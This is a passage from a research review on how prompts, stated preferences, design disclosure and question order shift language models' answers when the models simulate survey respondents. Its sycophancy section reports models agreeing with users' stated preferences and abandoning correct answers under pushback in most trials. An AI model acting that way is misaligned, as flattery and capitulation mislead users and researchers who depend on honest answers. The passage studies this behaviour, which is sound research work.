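In the ordinary game, the models defected or chose the neutral equivalent at most 25% of the time under any wording. When the prompt included the name, they cited tit-for-tat in their written reasoning, a well-known strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating. The name, or the strategy associated with it, seems to have influenced their choices more than the payoffs did.

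Choosing "cooperate" is defensible in the swapped game, though, because it now shortens a player's own sentence whatever the other player does. The evidence that the models were following the name therefore comes more from their stated reasoning than from their choice. The neutral version also changed the penalty from years in prison to lost dollars, and Ong ran each condition only 20 times.

### Prompts that reveal the experiment without naming it

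Omitting the game's name did not fully blind GPT-4o in Ong's experiment. Its reasoning shows that it recognised the prisoner's dilemma from the description and then misremembered some of the swapped payoffs as the usual ones.

This kind of recognition is common. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), in its version of September 2026, collected 576 studies that simulate social behaviour with language models. Six recent models correctly inferred the purpose of the simulation from its instructions in 65.2% of cases, and in about 84% for strategic games and for studies of conformity. So gpt-oss-120B may well have been able to recognise the Asch experiment under Bose's blind prompt. If it did, recognition alone was not enough to make it conform, and explicitly naming the experiment must have had a further effect.

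*The PIMMUR Principles* also tries to show that recognising an experiment changes how models behave. In an earlier simulation by another researcher, models saw a list of who was friends or enemies with whom, then decided how to change their own relationships. The groups often settled into the patterns predicted by the psychologist Fritz Heider's balance theory, such as "the enemy of my enemy is my friend", and some models cited Heider in their reasoning. In a redesigned version, the models had to infer the relationships from conversation, and the share of balanced groups fell from 60.7% to 34.4%. Tested separately, concealing the theory lowered the share by 26 points and giving the models varied personas lowered it by 14, while conversation alone made almost no difference. But some of the fall may come from losing the explicit list, which also gave the models the information they needed to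 form a balanced group.

When *GT-HarmBench* (2026) added numerical payoffs to realistic stories based on the prisoner's dilemma and a similar game, 14 models chose the self-interested textbook solution 7.7 percentage points more often on average. The numbers may have made the stories look like game theory exercises or made the self-interested option easier to find.

The 0% conformity rate under Bose's blind prompt also depends on how obviously wrong the group was. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six current models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on sentences with a missing word. Each model filled in each blank 100 times to show which words it favoured. It then chose between words in a multiple-choice question, first alone and then after reading the invented answers of up to ten other participants.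 The prompts named no experiment.

When ten participants chose another word that the model often used, it chose that word 49 percentage points more often than before. The increase was 30 points for a word it had never used but that was close in meaning to the word it used most, and there was no increase for a word with a very different meaning. Models can therefore conform a good deal even when the experiment isn't named, provided the group's answer is plausible. Most attitude questions have several plausible answers, so they resemble the sentence task more than the line task.

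### When a user reveals the wanted answer

A prompt can also state which answer someone wants without mentioning a study, and most research on sycophancy tests prompts of this kind. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions and allowed only "yes" or "no". Each decision had two defensible options, such as calling a cat Luna or Willow, and Parikh asked about both, so a preference for one option would cancel out. For the cat, the baseline question was "Is Luna the better choice?"

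When the user first said "I've settled on Luna", agreement rose by 24 percentage points on average and increased in 105 of the 106 models. "Luna is the better choice, right?" reveals the same preference, but it lowered agreement by 7.1 points on average. In five of the six model families that Parikh followed over time, older models tended to agree more when the user added "right?" and newer ones tended to agree less. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) uses this kind of "right?" question to illustrate sycophancy, so its example may already be out of date for many models.

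Orne suspected that blatant cues backfire, and the response to "right?" looks like an example, but "I've settled on Luna" is equally blatant and has the opposite effect. Parikh concludes that the resistant models are responding to the form of the request. More generally, researchers can't predict the direction of a demand effect just from knowing exactly what a prompt reveals.

The size of the drop also depends on the baseline. With "Should I go with Luna?" as the baseline, the drop for the corresponding "right?" version was 17.0 points. When the prompt mentioned both cat names, it was 1.4 points. Models said yes to 71% of the first kind of neutral question and 31% of the second, so the first left much more room for a drop. A "no" is also ambiguous, since it may mean that the model declines to judge a matter of taste.

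Later training seems to strengthen the response to a stated preference. Parikh tested successive versions of four open models, and in each, the effect of the phrase "I've settled on" grew after the base stage. In OLMo 3.1 32B, it rose from 19 to 42 points during training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, come closer to the opposite predictions that Mummolo and Peterson gave to people. They attach opposite opinions to the same item and compare how often the model gives a reference answer, such as "yes":

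S = log₁₀ [(P(yes | user leans yes) + τ) / (P(yes | user leans no) + τ)]

Here τ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a model answers "yes" 60% of the time when the user leans toward "yes" and 30% of the time when the user leans toward "no", S is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30. A negative score means the model tends to answer against the user's leaning.

On moral judgements about Reddit posts, average scores ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (a ratio of about 1.3) to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3 (a ratio of about 3.3). On questions from debate websites, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged −0.059, leaning slightly against the user. The measure can exaggerate because the ratio becomes very large when a model never gives the reference answer in one condition. Mistral's highest score, 5.97 on a task of choosing the better of two texts, is close to the formula's maximum of 6 when τ is one millionth.

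Bhalla and Gligorić found that models generally followed a user more when the user sounded certain, whereas Parikh found that models agreed more with "maybe?" than with "right?". Grammar probably explains much of the difference. Parikh compared two endings that ask for confirmation. In *SWAY*, certainty had its most consistent effect when the user's opinion was phrased as a command, and much less effect when it was phrased as a question.

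Many models can evidently identify the answer they gave and still give it up when a user pushes back. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 15 models choose the better of two responses and then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine of the models accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of trials. In another condition, Wu stated the model's choice correctly but pressed it to change its mind. The 13 models with usable data gave in at a median rate of 91.4%.

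These rates may not carry over to questionnaires. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports sycophantic agreement in 93% of cases under a casual prompt, but 5% under a neutral prompt and 2% under an expert one. A standard questionnaire is closer to the neutral prompt than to the casual one, so an opinion in its introduction may have less influence than the same opinion in a chat.

### A user's opinion and a researcher's hypothesis

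Agreeing with a user who says "I think remote work makes people lonely" leads to the same answer as confirming the hypothesis of a researcher who says "We predict that respondents will describe remote work as lonely." The reasons for the answer differ, because the user is making a claim about remote work and the researcher is making one about respondents.

*BASIL* (2025) points out that changing a prompt to provoke sycophancy may also introduce valid evidence, so a model that changes its answer may be updating rationally. A user's opinion about remote work could be such evidence. The researcher's prediction is better evidence of what other respondents say. That should matter more to a model playing a persona than to one giving its own view.

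The prediction also does not show whether the researcher hopes to be right. De Quidt and colleagues found that stating an expectation changed people's answers much less than asking for a favour. "I've settled on Luna" seems closer to asking for a favour, because the user has a stake in the answer. Models also learn from ratings by users who may enjoy agreement, and probably see far fewer examples of researchers rewarding a confirmed hypothesis. The 24-point effect of a user's preference is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a research hypothesis.

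A model might also infer the researcher's opinion from a task that never states it. In pilot work for *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025), GPT-4o wrote about Vladimir Putin and then rated him. It could choose which side to take in some conditions but not in others. The researchers suspected that when the model had no choice, it took the assignment as a sign of what they thought of Putin and answered accordingly. They called this a demand characteristic and added a line telling the model that the rating was a new task and that it should give its "true perceptions". That line is also a cue, and it could change the ratings whether or not the model had inferred the researchers' opinion.

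No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given models opposite research hypotheses about the same questionnaire item. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) studies a similar situation, in which someone who wants a particular research result pressures the model, but the model is the analyst rather than the respondent. It asks models to report statistical results under pressure toward either a significant finding or an unduly negative one, and it varies what the data really show. It scores changes in factual claims separately from changes in tone.

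Opposite hypotheses would let a researcher separate two reactions that a single hypothesis mixes together. Let U be the average rating when the prompt predicts a high answer, D the average when it predicts a low one, and N the average after a neutral sentence of similar length. Then

following the prediction = (U − D) / 2

general shift = (U + D) / 2 − N

Suppose a model rates "I get stressed out easily" at 2.5 after the neutral sentence, 2.2 when the prompt predicts high stress and 1.8 when it predicts low stress. Any mention of the research lowers the rating by 0.5 points, and the prediction then moves it 0.2 points in the predicted direction. A researcher who tried only the prediction of high stress would see the rating drop and might conclude that the model was answering against the hypothesis. The score that Bhalla and Gligorić use would miss the 0.5-point drop, because it compares two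 opposite opinions with each other and has no neutral condition.

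## Hiding or disclosing the design when a model stands in for people

Researchers hide an experiment's design from human participants so that they can't tailor their answers to it. Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, argue that the same precaution can spoil an experiment in which a language model plays the participants. Reading that a pack of cola costs $12 today doesn't change a human shopper's income, habits or memory of past prices. A simulated shopper has only what the model infers from the prompt. If the prompt gives little besides the price, the model may use the price to infer what kind of shopper and shop are involved, so changing the price can also change those inferences.

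### Setting a price and observing one

The argument depends on the difference between two probabilities, where D is the price and Y is the decision to buy. P(Y|D) is the probability that a shopper buys when the price happens to be D. P(Y|do(D)) is the probability that she buys when somebody sets the price to D regardless of the circumstances.

Suppose a shop charges $8 for a pack of cola on cool days and $10 on hot days, and half the days are hot.

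| Weather | Price the shop charges | Shoppers who would buy at $8 | Shoppers who would buy at $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | $8 | 50% | 30% |
| Hot | $10 | 80% | 60% |

In the shop's records, 50% of shoppers bought at $8 and 60% bought at $10, because every $10 day was hot. P(buy | $10) is therefore 60%. If a researcher instead sets the price by tossing a coin each morning, each price falls equally often on hot and cool days. P(buy | do($10)) is then (30 + 60) / 2 = 45%, compared with 65% at $8. The higher price actually makes shoppers less likely to buy, although the records make it look as if it makes them more likely to.

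Gui and Toubia write the purchase as βD + U, where β is the effect of the price and U is everything else that matters, such as the weather. The slope in the shop's records is

slope = β + Cov(U, D) / Var(D)

In the example, β is −10 percentage points per dollar, and the link between price and weather adds 15, so the slope in the records is +5. Setting the price at random removes that link, so the slope becomes −10.

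When a prompt gives only a price, the researcher could be asking about a price that shops chose or one set at random. Most text about prices describes ones that shops chose for a reason, so a model may answer the first question when the researcher meant the second. Gui and Toubia prove that no model, however advanced, can answer both questions correctly if the prompt is the same for both. The proof is sound, but it doesn't show that a blinded prompt must fail. A researcher who always means a price set at random only needs a model that interprets prompts that way, and whether current models do is an empirical question.

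### The grocery experiment

Gui and Toubia chose 40 popular grocery and household products and gave each one 11 prices, from zero to twice its regular price. They first had GPT-4o-mini fill in blanks about a shopping trip at each price. As the price rose, the model filled in higher values for the price the shopper had paid last time, the price of a competing brand and the number of days until the product expired.

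The change in the last price paid is an error, because a price set today can't alter an earlier purchase. The change in the competing brand's price may not be an error, because someone who reads that a pack of cola costs $16 may also imagine an expensive shop. If real respondents do this, a good simulation should too. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) lists the ability to fill in missing information as one reason that models can make predictions in new settings. The blanks also show only what GPT-4o-mini infers when asked, which may not be what influences its purchases.

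To compare GPT-4o-mini's purchases with people's, Gui and Toubia recruited a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and excluded nine who failed attention checks. Each person decided whether to buy each of the 40 products at a random price, and fewer people bought as prices rose. GPT-4o-mini answered the same question as a customer, 50 times for each product and price, from prompts that didn't mention random pricing. Its average demand curve was an upside-down U, with fewer purchases at low and high prices than in the middle. The shape remained when Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero, which is rare in real shops. This may be because the model treated very cheap products as close to expiring, as the inferred expiry dates suggest.

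*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier study in which Brand and colleagues considered it promising when a model's demand curve did not fall steadily, because such a curve might reveal something new about consumers. In the grocery experiment, the human survey rules out that the upside-down U reveals anything new about them.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, though. A person who has just seen cat food offered for free and toilet paper at double the usual price can tell that the prices are arbitrary, but each prompt gave GPT-4o-mini only one product at one price. Gui and Toubia acknowledge this difference in format, and it may account for part of the gap.

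The problem has not disappeared with newer models. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, tested six of them, including Gemini 3 Flash. In one experiment, they gave each simulated person an age and a sex, followed by a leading statement that favoured one answer to a political survey question. They then asked, in separate branches of the conversation, about characteristics such as the person's race, citizenship and political party. A statement in a survey can't change a real person's race, so if the answers depend on the statement, the model is simulating different people in the two conditions. Lin and colleagues measured the difference as

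distance = ½ Σ |P(z | statement 1) − P(z | statement 2)|

where z runs over the possible answers. If 40% of the simulated people were Republicans after one statement and 60% after the other, and the rest were Democrats, the distance would be ½ (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2.

The distances were substantial across the models. Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model, had the largest distance in the survey experiment but very little in conversations about films, so drift does not simply increase or decrease with a model's ability. The distances overstate the problem somewhat, because random variation alone keeps them above zero and the survey measure included political ideology and answers to five other political questions. A leading statement might influence those answers in real people too, or a model might adjust them to agree with the statement, so race and citizenship are cleaner checks.

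### Why background details helped and then hurt

One remedy is to describe the shopper and the shop, so that the model has less to infer. Gui and Toubia created 500 personas per product, with characteristics such as age, income and occupation. The personas brought the model's demand curve closer to the human one but did not fully correct it.

For Coca-Cola, they also stated that a competing brand cost $8.26, Coca-Cola's own regular price. The simulated shoppers then bought Coca-Cola at $8.26 or less and refused it above that price. Real shoppers often don't notice what the other brand costs, or prefer one brand anyway. Stating the competing price kept the model from inferring one but also made that price decisive. Consumer researchers call this focalism, where a question draws attention to a factor and so gives it more weight than it would have in real life. In Orne's terms, the added detail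 is a cue to what the researcher considers relevant.

Gui and Toubia examined this trade-off more systematically with a panel of consumers who had taken the same pricing survey and whose traits were already on record. They added the traits to the prompt in 12 steps and measured the mean absolute error, the average gap between the shares of simulated shoppers and real people who bought a product at a given price. An error of 0.10 is an average gap of 10 percentage points.

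| Details added to the prompt | Total number of details | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics, religion and politics | 14 | 0.225 |
| How readily the person spends money | 15 | 0.097 |
| Patience about money | 17 | 0.099 |
| Aversion to risk and to loss | 19 | 0.148 |
| Financial literacy and numeracy | 21 | 0.171 |
| Mental accounting, decision style, minimalism and environmental attitudes | 25 | 0.203 |
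| Big Five personality scores | 30 | 0.193 |

When Gui and Toubia added a single score to the prompt for how readily someone spends money, the error fell by more than half. Adding 15 more details brought back three quarters of the error that the score had removed. They suspect focalism, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever information is in focus. But they added the details in one fixed order, so the error may have risen because of what the later details said or because the prompt became too long.

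The relevance of the details in a survey prompt seems to matter more than their number. When Lin and colleagues added region, income, education and marital status, the simulated people in the two conditions became less alike in several models. Details about the survey question, added later, made them more alike.

Adding one relevant fact to the prompt also changed the result of a hiring simulation by Horton and colleagues, in which employers chose between two applicants for a dishwashing job. A $15 minimum wage raised the average wage of the person hired by $1.31. When the prompt also gave $12 as the typical wage for the job, the increase was $1.98, about half as much again. This comparison doesn't show which estimate is closer to what real employers would do.

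### Disclosing how the prices were set

Gui and Toubia's preferred remedy is to tell the model where the price came from. In their blinded prompt, they told the model that it was a customer. In their unblinded prompt, they told it that it was "an expert in predicting customer behavior" and that a customer was taking a survey. They gave the range from which the price was randomly drawn and explained that the customer saw only one price and didn't know about the randomisation, but they didn't include a prediction of what customers would do.

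The unblinded prompt reduced the error in every GPT model they tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, by between 1% and more than 60%. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, meaning that they trained it further, on the human survey answers. To see whether the training carried over to unfamiliar products, they divided the products into four groups, such as beverages and household supplies, and always tested the model on a group that they had left out of its training. These are the mean absolute errors:

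| Version of GPT-4o-mini | Blinded prompt at test | Unblinded prompt at test |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Fine-tuned with blinded prompts | 0.134 | 0.128 |
| Fine-tuned with unblinded prompts | 0.130 | 0.113 |

With the blinded prompt, the original model's average error was above 0.5, which is worse than always predicting 50% could do. Disclosing the design lowered the error by a quarter, to about 0.40. Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on human answers, which lowered the error to 0.134 even with blinded prompts during both fine-tuning and prediction. Unblinding the prompts at both stages lowered it by about another 16%, to 0.113.

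Disclosure helped more when the training data were mixed. When Gui and Toubia added 10,000 Amazon purchase records, none of which showed someone deciding not to buy, the error rose to 0.233 with blinded prompts at both stages but only to 0.120 with unblinded ones. They conclude that disclosure helps the model distinguish experimental data from ordinary sales records. A simpler explanation is possible. The Amazon examples and the blinded survey examples both began by telling the model that it was a customer, so the expert prompt may have worked mainly by giving the survey data a different label. That prompt lowered the error to 0.126 even in a model fine-tuned with blinded prompts, perhaps because it did not resemble the opening of the Amazon examples.

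A lower average error also doesn't guarantee a better estimate of how a price change affects purchases. Suppose 60% of people buy a product at $8 and 40% buy it at $10. A simulation that predicts 45% and 25% is off by 15 points at each price but gets the 20-point drop right. One that predicts 55% and 45% is off by only 5 points at each price but underestimates the drop by half.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found this kind of mismatch when they simulated a climate experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Three language models' errors in predicting individual answers were only 1.07 times as large as those of standard regression models, but their errors in estimating the interventions' effects were 2.1 times as large. Giving the models examples from similar respondents produced the lowest error on individual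 answers but worsened the estimated effects in eight of nine comparisons. Gui and Toubia's measure is less vulnerable to this problem because it compares groups at 11 prices, but it does not measure the slope of the demand curve directly.

The unblinded prompt might also have worked as a cue. Mentioning randomly drawn prices could lead a model to the textbook rule that people buy less as prices rise. The people in this survey followed that rule, so a model that applied it mechanically would have improved without otherwise using the information about randomisation. A better test would use a product that people buy more often when it is expensive, for instance because they take the price as a sign of quality.

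### The role changed along with the disclosure

The unblinded prompt changed several things at once. It gave the model the role of an expert instead of a customer, mentioned a survey and described the randomisation. It also stated the lowest and highest prices, which revealed the regular price because they were zero and twice that price. Any of these changes could have reduced the error.

Gui and Toubia had a good reason to change the role. Nobody told the human respondents about the randomisation, so a simulated customer who knew about it would differ from them. An expert can know the design and still predict the behaviour of someone who doesn't. But this left two of the four combinations of role and disclosure untested:

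| | Model as customer | Model as expert |
|---|---|---|
| Design hidden | Blinded prompt | Not tested |
| Design disclosed | Not tested | Unblinded prompt |

If an expert who wasn't told about the design predicted purchases as well as the informed expert, the role would explain the improvement. A researcher could also tell a simulated customer about the randomisation, for example by mentioning that the shop draws its prices by lottery.

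*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of what the role does by itself. The human data came from 843 Americans who rated their support, from 1 to 4, for affordable housing 2 miles from their home and an eighth of a mile away. Support was 0.465 points lower for the nearby project, and the drop was 0.285 points larger among homeowners than among renters. The researchers put the same questions to eight open models with descriptions of respondents, such as a Republican with a mortgage. Qwen 2.5 14B came closest to the human difference between owners and renters, with a difference of 0.242 points, but its overall drop of 0.644 points was too large.

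They then gave Qwen the same descriptions and questions with three different instructions, over 270 runs. The model had to continue as the respondent, predict a plausible answer from the respondent, or complete a survey record. Compared with answering as the respondent, the other two instructions had these effects:

| Instruction | Overall drop in support | Extra drop among owners |
|---|---|---|
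| Predict the respondent's answer | 0.245 smaller | 0.036 larger |
| Complete a survey record | 0.611 smaller | 0.185 larger |

The changes in the overall drop were statistically clear, but the changes in the owner–renter difference were not. If Qwen's drop when answering as the respondent was again 0.644, asking for a prediction reduced it to about 0.40, which is closer to the human figure, and asking for a survey record almost eliminated it. Changing the model's role can therefore improve or ruin a simulation without further disclosure of the design, and some of Gui and Toubia's improvement may have come from the role.

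The housing study can't show how much disclosing the design matters, because it used a different model and subject from Gui and Toubia's study, and Qwen rated both distances in every run. Each version of the prompt therefore revealed that distance varied, whereas Gui and Toubia's simulated customer saw a single price. The owner–renter result is also inconclusive, because a change of 0.185 is about two thirds as large as the difference between owners and renters in the human data.

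Cai and colleagues also tested whether earlier questions changed the answers. Before the housing items, the model received ten questions from the start of the original survey, eight true-or-false questions about affordable housing, both sets, or neither. Qwen's overall drop in support was 0.289 points smaller with both sets than with neither. The combined effect was 0.461 points less than the sum of the separate effects, so a researcher could not have predicted it by testing each set alone. The owner–renter difference again showed no clear change. Questions about affordable housing reveal the survey's subject, but they also present claims that could influence an opinion, and this experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

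Mistral 7B, the other model in these tests, often failed to give usable answers. In the test of preceding questions, it completed only 171 of 720 runs, and the only respondents with complete answers in all four conditions were Democrats. Analysing only the completed runs would have reduced the study from three political groups to one.

### Disclosure for prediction and for measurement

Disclosing the design improved the simulation of shoppers but distorted answers in other studies. GPT-4 gave more flattering answers about itself when told it was taking a personality survey. In Bose's PsyAgentBench, one model repeated a group's wrong answer only when the prompt named the conformity experiment. These results are compatible because the studies differed in their aim, the model's role and what the prompt disclosed.

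Gui and Toubia wanted to predict people's answers, and they had real people's answers for comparison. If disclosing the design brings the model's answers closer to the human ones, the simulation has improved, whatever the reason. A researcher who wants to measure the model's own personality has no such external standard. She wants to know the model's usual answers, so a disclosure that changes them interferes with the measurement.

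The effect of disclosing a study's design depends on the role the model plays. An expert who knows how a survey works can still predict the answers of customers who don't. But a participant in a conformity experiment gives its own answers, and it knows whatever the prompt reveals about the experiment.

The content of the disclosure matters as well. A statement that a computer drew the price at random describes the *design*. It doesn't directly indicate whether people will buy more or less at a higher price. "We expect people to buy less as the price rises" states the *hypothesis*, and the name of a famous experiment can do much the same. The two can overlap, since mentioning that the price varies suggests that the researcher is interested in its effect. These considerations lead to different defaults:

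| Aim | Design | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Predict people who did not know the design | Disclose it to a model in the role of a predictor, and add that the respondents did not know it | Withhold it |
| Predict people whom the researchers told about the study | Disclose it, and specify what the respondents knew | Include it only if the respondents read it |
| Measure the model's own answers | Withhold it, except in a separate condition that tests the effect of disclosure | Withhold it, with the same exception |

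A model answering as itself can also infer unstated circumstances from a blinded prompt. These inferences are part of the behaviour under study, because the model isn't standing in for a human shopper whose income and past purchases should stay the same. They become a problem when a researcher attributes a change in the answers to one word in the prompt, although that word also changed the situation the model inferred.

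Disclosing the design is only a starting point for prediction, because better prompts do not guarantee correct conclusions about people. Hullman and colleagues explain that even errors that average zero can bias a comparison. If a model overestimates Democrats' donations and underestimates Republicans' by the same amount, its overall average may be right while the difference between the parties is wrong. They consider better prompts useful for exploratory work, such as choosing which experiment to run on people. For firmer conclusions, they favour collecting some human answers to the same questions and using them to correct the model's errors statistically.

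## The influence of earlier questions and answers

People remember earlier questions when they answer later ones, so a questionnaire can influence their answers without revealing its purpose. Survey researchers have studied these order effects since the 1940s, usually by giving random halves of a sample the same questions in opposite orders. When a language model receives several items in one conversation, its context contains the earlier questions and its own answers to them. These may change its later answers whether or not it recognises that it is being tested.

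### How one question changes the next

In 1948, 37% of Americans who were asked whether the United States should admit Communist news reporters said yes when this question came first. Among those who were first asked whether a country like Russia should admit American reporters, 73% said yes. *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) attributes such results to a norm of evenhandedness, which makes it hard for people who have just claimed a right for their own side to deny it to the other side.

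The table shows how the share of people who said yes changed in four classic experiments. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) describes one of them, a 1997 Gallup poll about Bill Clinton and Al Gore.

| Question | Yes when it came first | Yes when it came second | Question before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit Communist reporters? | 37% | 73% | Should Russia admit American ones? |
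| Let unions fund campaigns? | 23% | 16% | Let businesses do so? |
| Let businesses fund campaigns? | 13% | 24% | Let unions do so? |
| Is Clinton honest? | 50% | 57% | Is Gore honest? |
| Is Gore honest? | 68% | 60% | Is Clinton honest? |
| Allow abortion for a married woman who wants no more children? | 61% | 48% | Allow it for a likely serious birth defect? |

In the first five rows, the second answer moved toward the answer people tended to give to the earlier question, which psychologists call assimilation. In the last row it moved away from it, which they call contrast.

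An earlier question can cause these shifts in at least three ways. It can bring information to mind, as when a question about Clinton reminds people of things that are also relevant to Gore. It can set a standard of comparison, just as a medium weight feels light after a heavy one. Or it can change what people think the next question means.

The abortion experiment by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser could involve either of the last two. Many people consider a likely birth defect such a strong reason for abortion that simply wanting no more children may seem weak beside it. Alternatively, people who have just answered about birth defects may assume that the researcher is now asking about other reasons, and leave birth defects out of consideration. Question order affected only the answers about wanting no more children; support for abortion in the case of a birth defect was 83–84% in either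 order.

Some evidence counts against the subtraction explanation. When George Bishop and his colleagues asked people why they favoured or opposed abortion for the married woman, nobody mentioned birth defects. Smith, in *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*, adds that support fell just as much among people who opposed abortion even for a birth defect (19% to 6%) as among those who accepted it (69% to 56%). The opponents had no good reason to subtract, but this comparison includes only about 50 of them in each group. Smith suggests that the first question instead narrows the meaning of the second for everybody. People who read "wants no more children" on its own can imagine a sympathetic case, but after a question about birth defects the phrase plainly means a woman with no special circumstances.

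Stark and colleagues repeated the abortion experiment between 2013 and 2015 with 14 samples from 12 countries. Support was lower when the question came second in 13 of the 14 samples, and significantly lower in 12. It dropped by 10 points in a Gallup sample of Americans and by 21 in one German sample. It also dropped by 10 points in Denmark, where about 92% of people accepted abortion for either reason, so neither reason looked much stronger than the other. Comparison and subtraction both require one reason to look stronger, so Stark and colleagues conclude that something else may explain the effect in Denmark and perhaps elsewhere.

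### Satisfaction with marriage and with life

Schwarz, Strack and Mai (1991), in *Assimilation and contrast effects in part-whole question sequences*, found both assimilation and contrast with the same pair of questions, which asked people how satisfied they were with their marriage and with their life as a whole. The two ratings correlated at 0.32 when the life question came first and at 0.67 when the marriage question came first, presumably because marriage was then fresh in people's minds. Satisfaction with marriage accounted for about 10% of the variation in life satisfaction in the first case and about 45% in the second.

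In a third version, the marriage question still came first, but an introductory sentence presented the two questions as belonging together. The correlation fell to 0.18. People avoid repeating themselves in conversation, so respondents who saw the questions as a pair took "life as a whole" to mean life apart from their marriage. The introduction reversed the effect of the earlier question even though it contained nothing about the purpose of the study.

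Researchers disagree about how reliable such effects are. Replication Index, a blog that criticises research practices in psychology, cites a 2005 meta-analysis by Schimmack and Oishi to argue that earlier items have only a small and inconsistent effect on reported life satisfaction. In the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, asking about marriage first raised reported general happiness. Among people with very happy marriages, the share who called themselves very happy in general rose from 47.5% to 56.1%. But Smith notes that this result contradicts a similar experiment by Schuman and Presser.

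### When the shift depends on the earlier answer

The marriage figures also illustrate what Smith calls a conditional order effect, in which a question's influence depends on how the respondent answered it. Among people whose marriages were less than very happy, the same change of order raised reported general happiness by only about 3 points, which could be due to chance in groups of that size.

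Trust in business is a clearer case. Some respondents first answered questions about alienation, including whether "the rich get richer and the poor get poorer". Among people who agreed with that statement, 11.9% had a great deal of confidence in major companies when the alienation questions came first, compared with 22.6% when the confidence question came first. Among those who disagreed, the figures were 38.9% and 39.2%. When Smith divided people more finely, the few who agreed with none of the alienation statements had *more* confidence in companies after answering them. These opposite shifts partly cancel in the overall average.

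In 8 of the 10 examples Smith examined, the shift occurred wholly or mainly among people who had given particular answers to the earlier question. But people who agree that the rich get richer also differ in politics and income from those who don't. A researcher cannot randomly assign people's sincere answers, but she can write an earlier answer into a model's conversation.

### Priming without a guess about the purpose

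Priming is the influence of earlier material on a later answer, whether or not the respondent infers a purpose. A demand effect requires the respondent to infer something about what the researcher expects or wants. A woman who has just thought about her happy marriage can rate her life more highly without wondering what the study is for. Respondents who leave marriage out of "life as a whole" are inferring what the researcher is asking, but not which answer the researcher hopes for.

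It is less clear whether the norm of evenhandedness produces a demand effect. People may apply it because they believe in fairness, or because they have noticed that the second question tests whether they are fair. Only the latter would be a demand effect, and the percentages are the same either way.

Question-order effects are also distinct from behavioural priming, a field in which some well-known results failed to replicate. In 1996, John Bargh and colleagues reported that students walked more slowly after unscrambling sentences containing words associated with old age. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues timed the walk with automatic sensors in 2012 and found no such effect. In a second experiment, primed students walked more slowly only when the experimenters expected them to, which suggests that cues from the experimenters contributed to the original result.

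That failure is a reason to doubt that a few incidental words change unrelated behaviour. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that a question about one kind of abortion changes the answer to a question about another, an effect Stark and colleagues found across many countries. The satisfaction results are less well supported.

### A model's first answer and its second

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, assigns the first answer, which Smith could not do. The study covers 22 open-weight models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters and 120 entities (activities, foods, animals and social groups). Each entity has six yes/no questions, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess mainly a hobby?", which make 30 ordered pairs per entity and 3,600 in all.

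For each pair of questions, Armstrong prompts the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey. The conversation then contains the first question, an answer that Armstrong has inserted as if the model had given it, and the second question. The inserted answer is "Yes" in one version and "No" in the other. The two versions are otherwise identical, so any difference in the second answer comes from that word.

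Armstrong calls the difference the coupling. It compares log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of Yes divided by the probability of No:

coupling = log-odds of Yes after a first Yes − log-odds of Yes after a first No

Suppose a model answers that chess is physically demanding with probability 0.80 after answering that chess is a sport, and 0.60 after answering that it isn't. The log-odds are ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 and ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41, so the coupling, which is the difference between them, is 0.98. If the second question is instead whether chess is mainly a hobby, the probabilities might be 0.40 and 0.70. The coupling is then −0.41 − 0.85, or about −1.25. It is negative because a first Yes makes a second Yes less likely.

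Two answers with a negative coupling can still be consistent. For example, someone who regards chess as a sport has some reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong does not score whether each shift makes the two answers more coherent, so a coupling measures influence but not whether that influence is sensible.

The inserted answer changed the probability of Yes by 6 to 22 percentage points on average in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in the other, Qwen3-0.6B. That very small model mostly repeated the inserted answer, with a positive coupling for every pair. Only four of the 19 instruction-tuned models had positive couplings for more than half the pairs. The three base models leaned toward repetition, and their instruction-tuned counterparts did so less. In Mistral 7B, for example, the share of positive couplings was 93% before instruction tuning and 48% after it.

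Measuring a change in log-odds can overstate its effect on a questionnaire score. A coupling of 1 moves a probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but only from 0.990 to 0.996. In about two thirds of the test pairs, the model already gave its answer to the second question a probability of at least 0.99 when asked that question alone.

### Removing one internal direction

Armstrong then looked for the influence in the models' activations, subtracting those after "No" from those after "Yes" to get a direction for each question. If two questions had similar directions, answering "Yes" to one first tended to make a "Yes" to the other more likely. Across the 22 models, the correlation between the similarity of the directions and the coupling ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 on entities held back for testing.

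Averaging over questions gives one direction *g* that all the topics share. To remove it, Armstrong replaced each activation's position along *g* with a fixed average taken from ordinary text:

new h = h − (h · g − m) g

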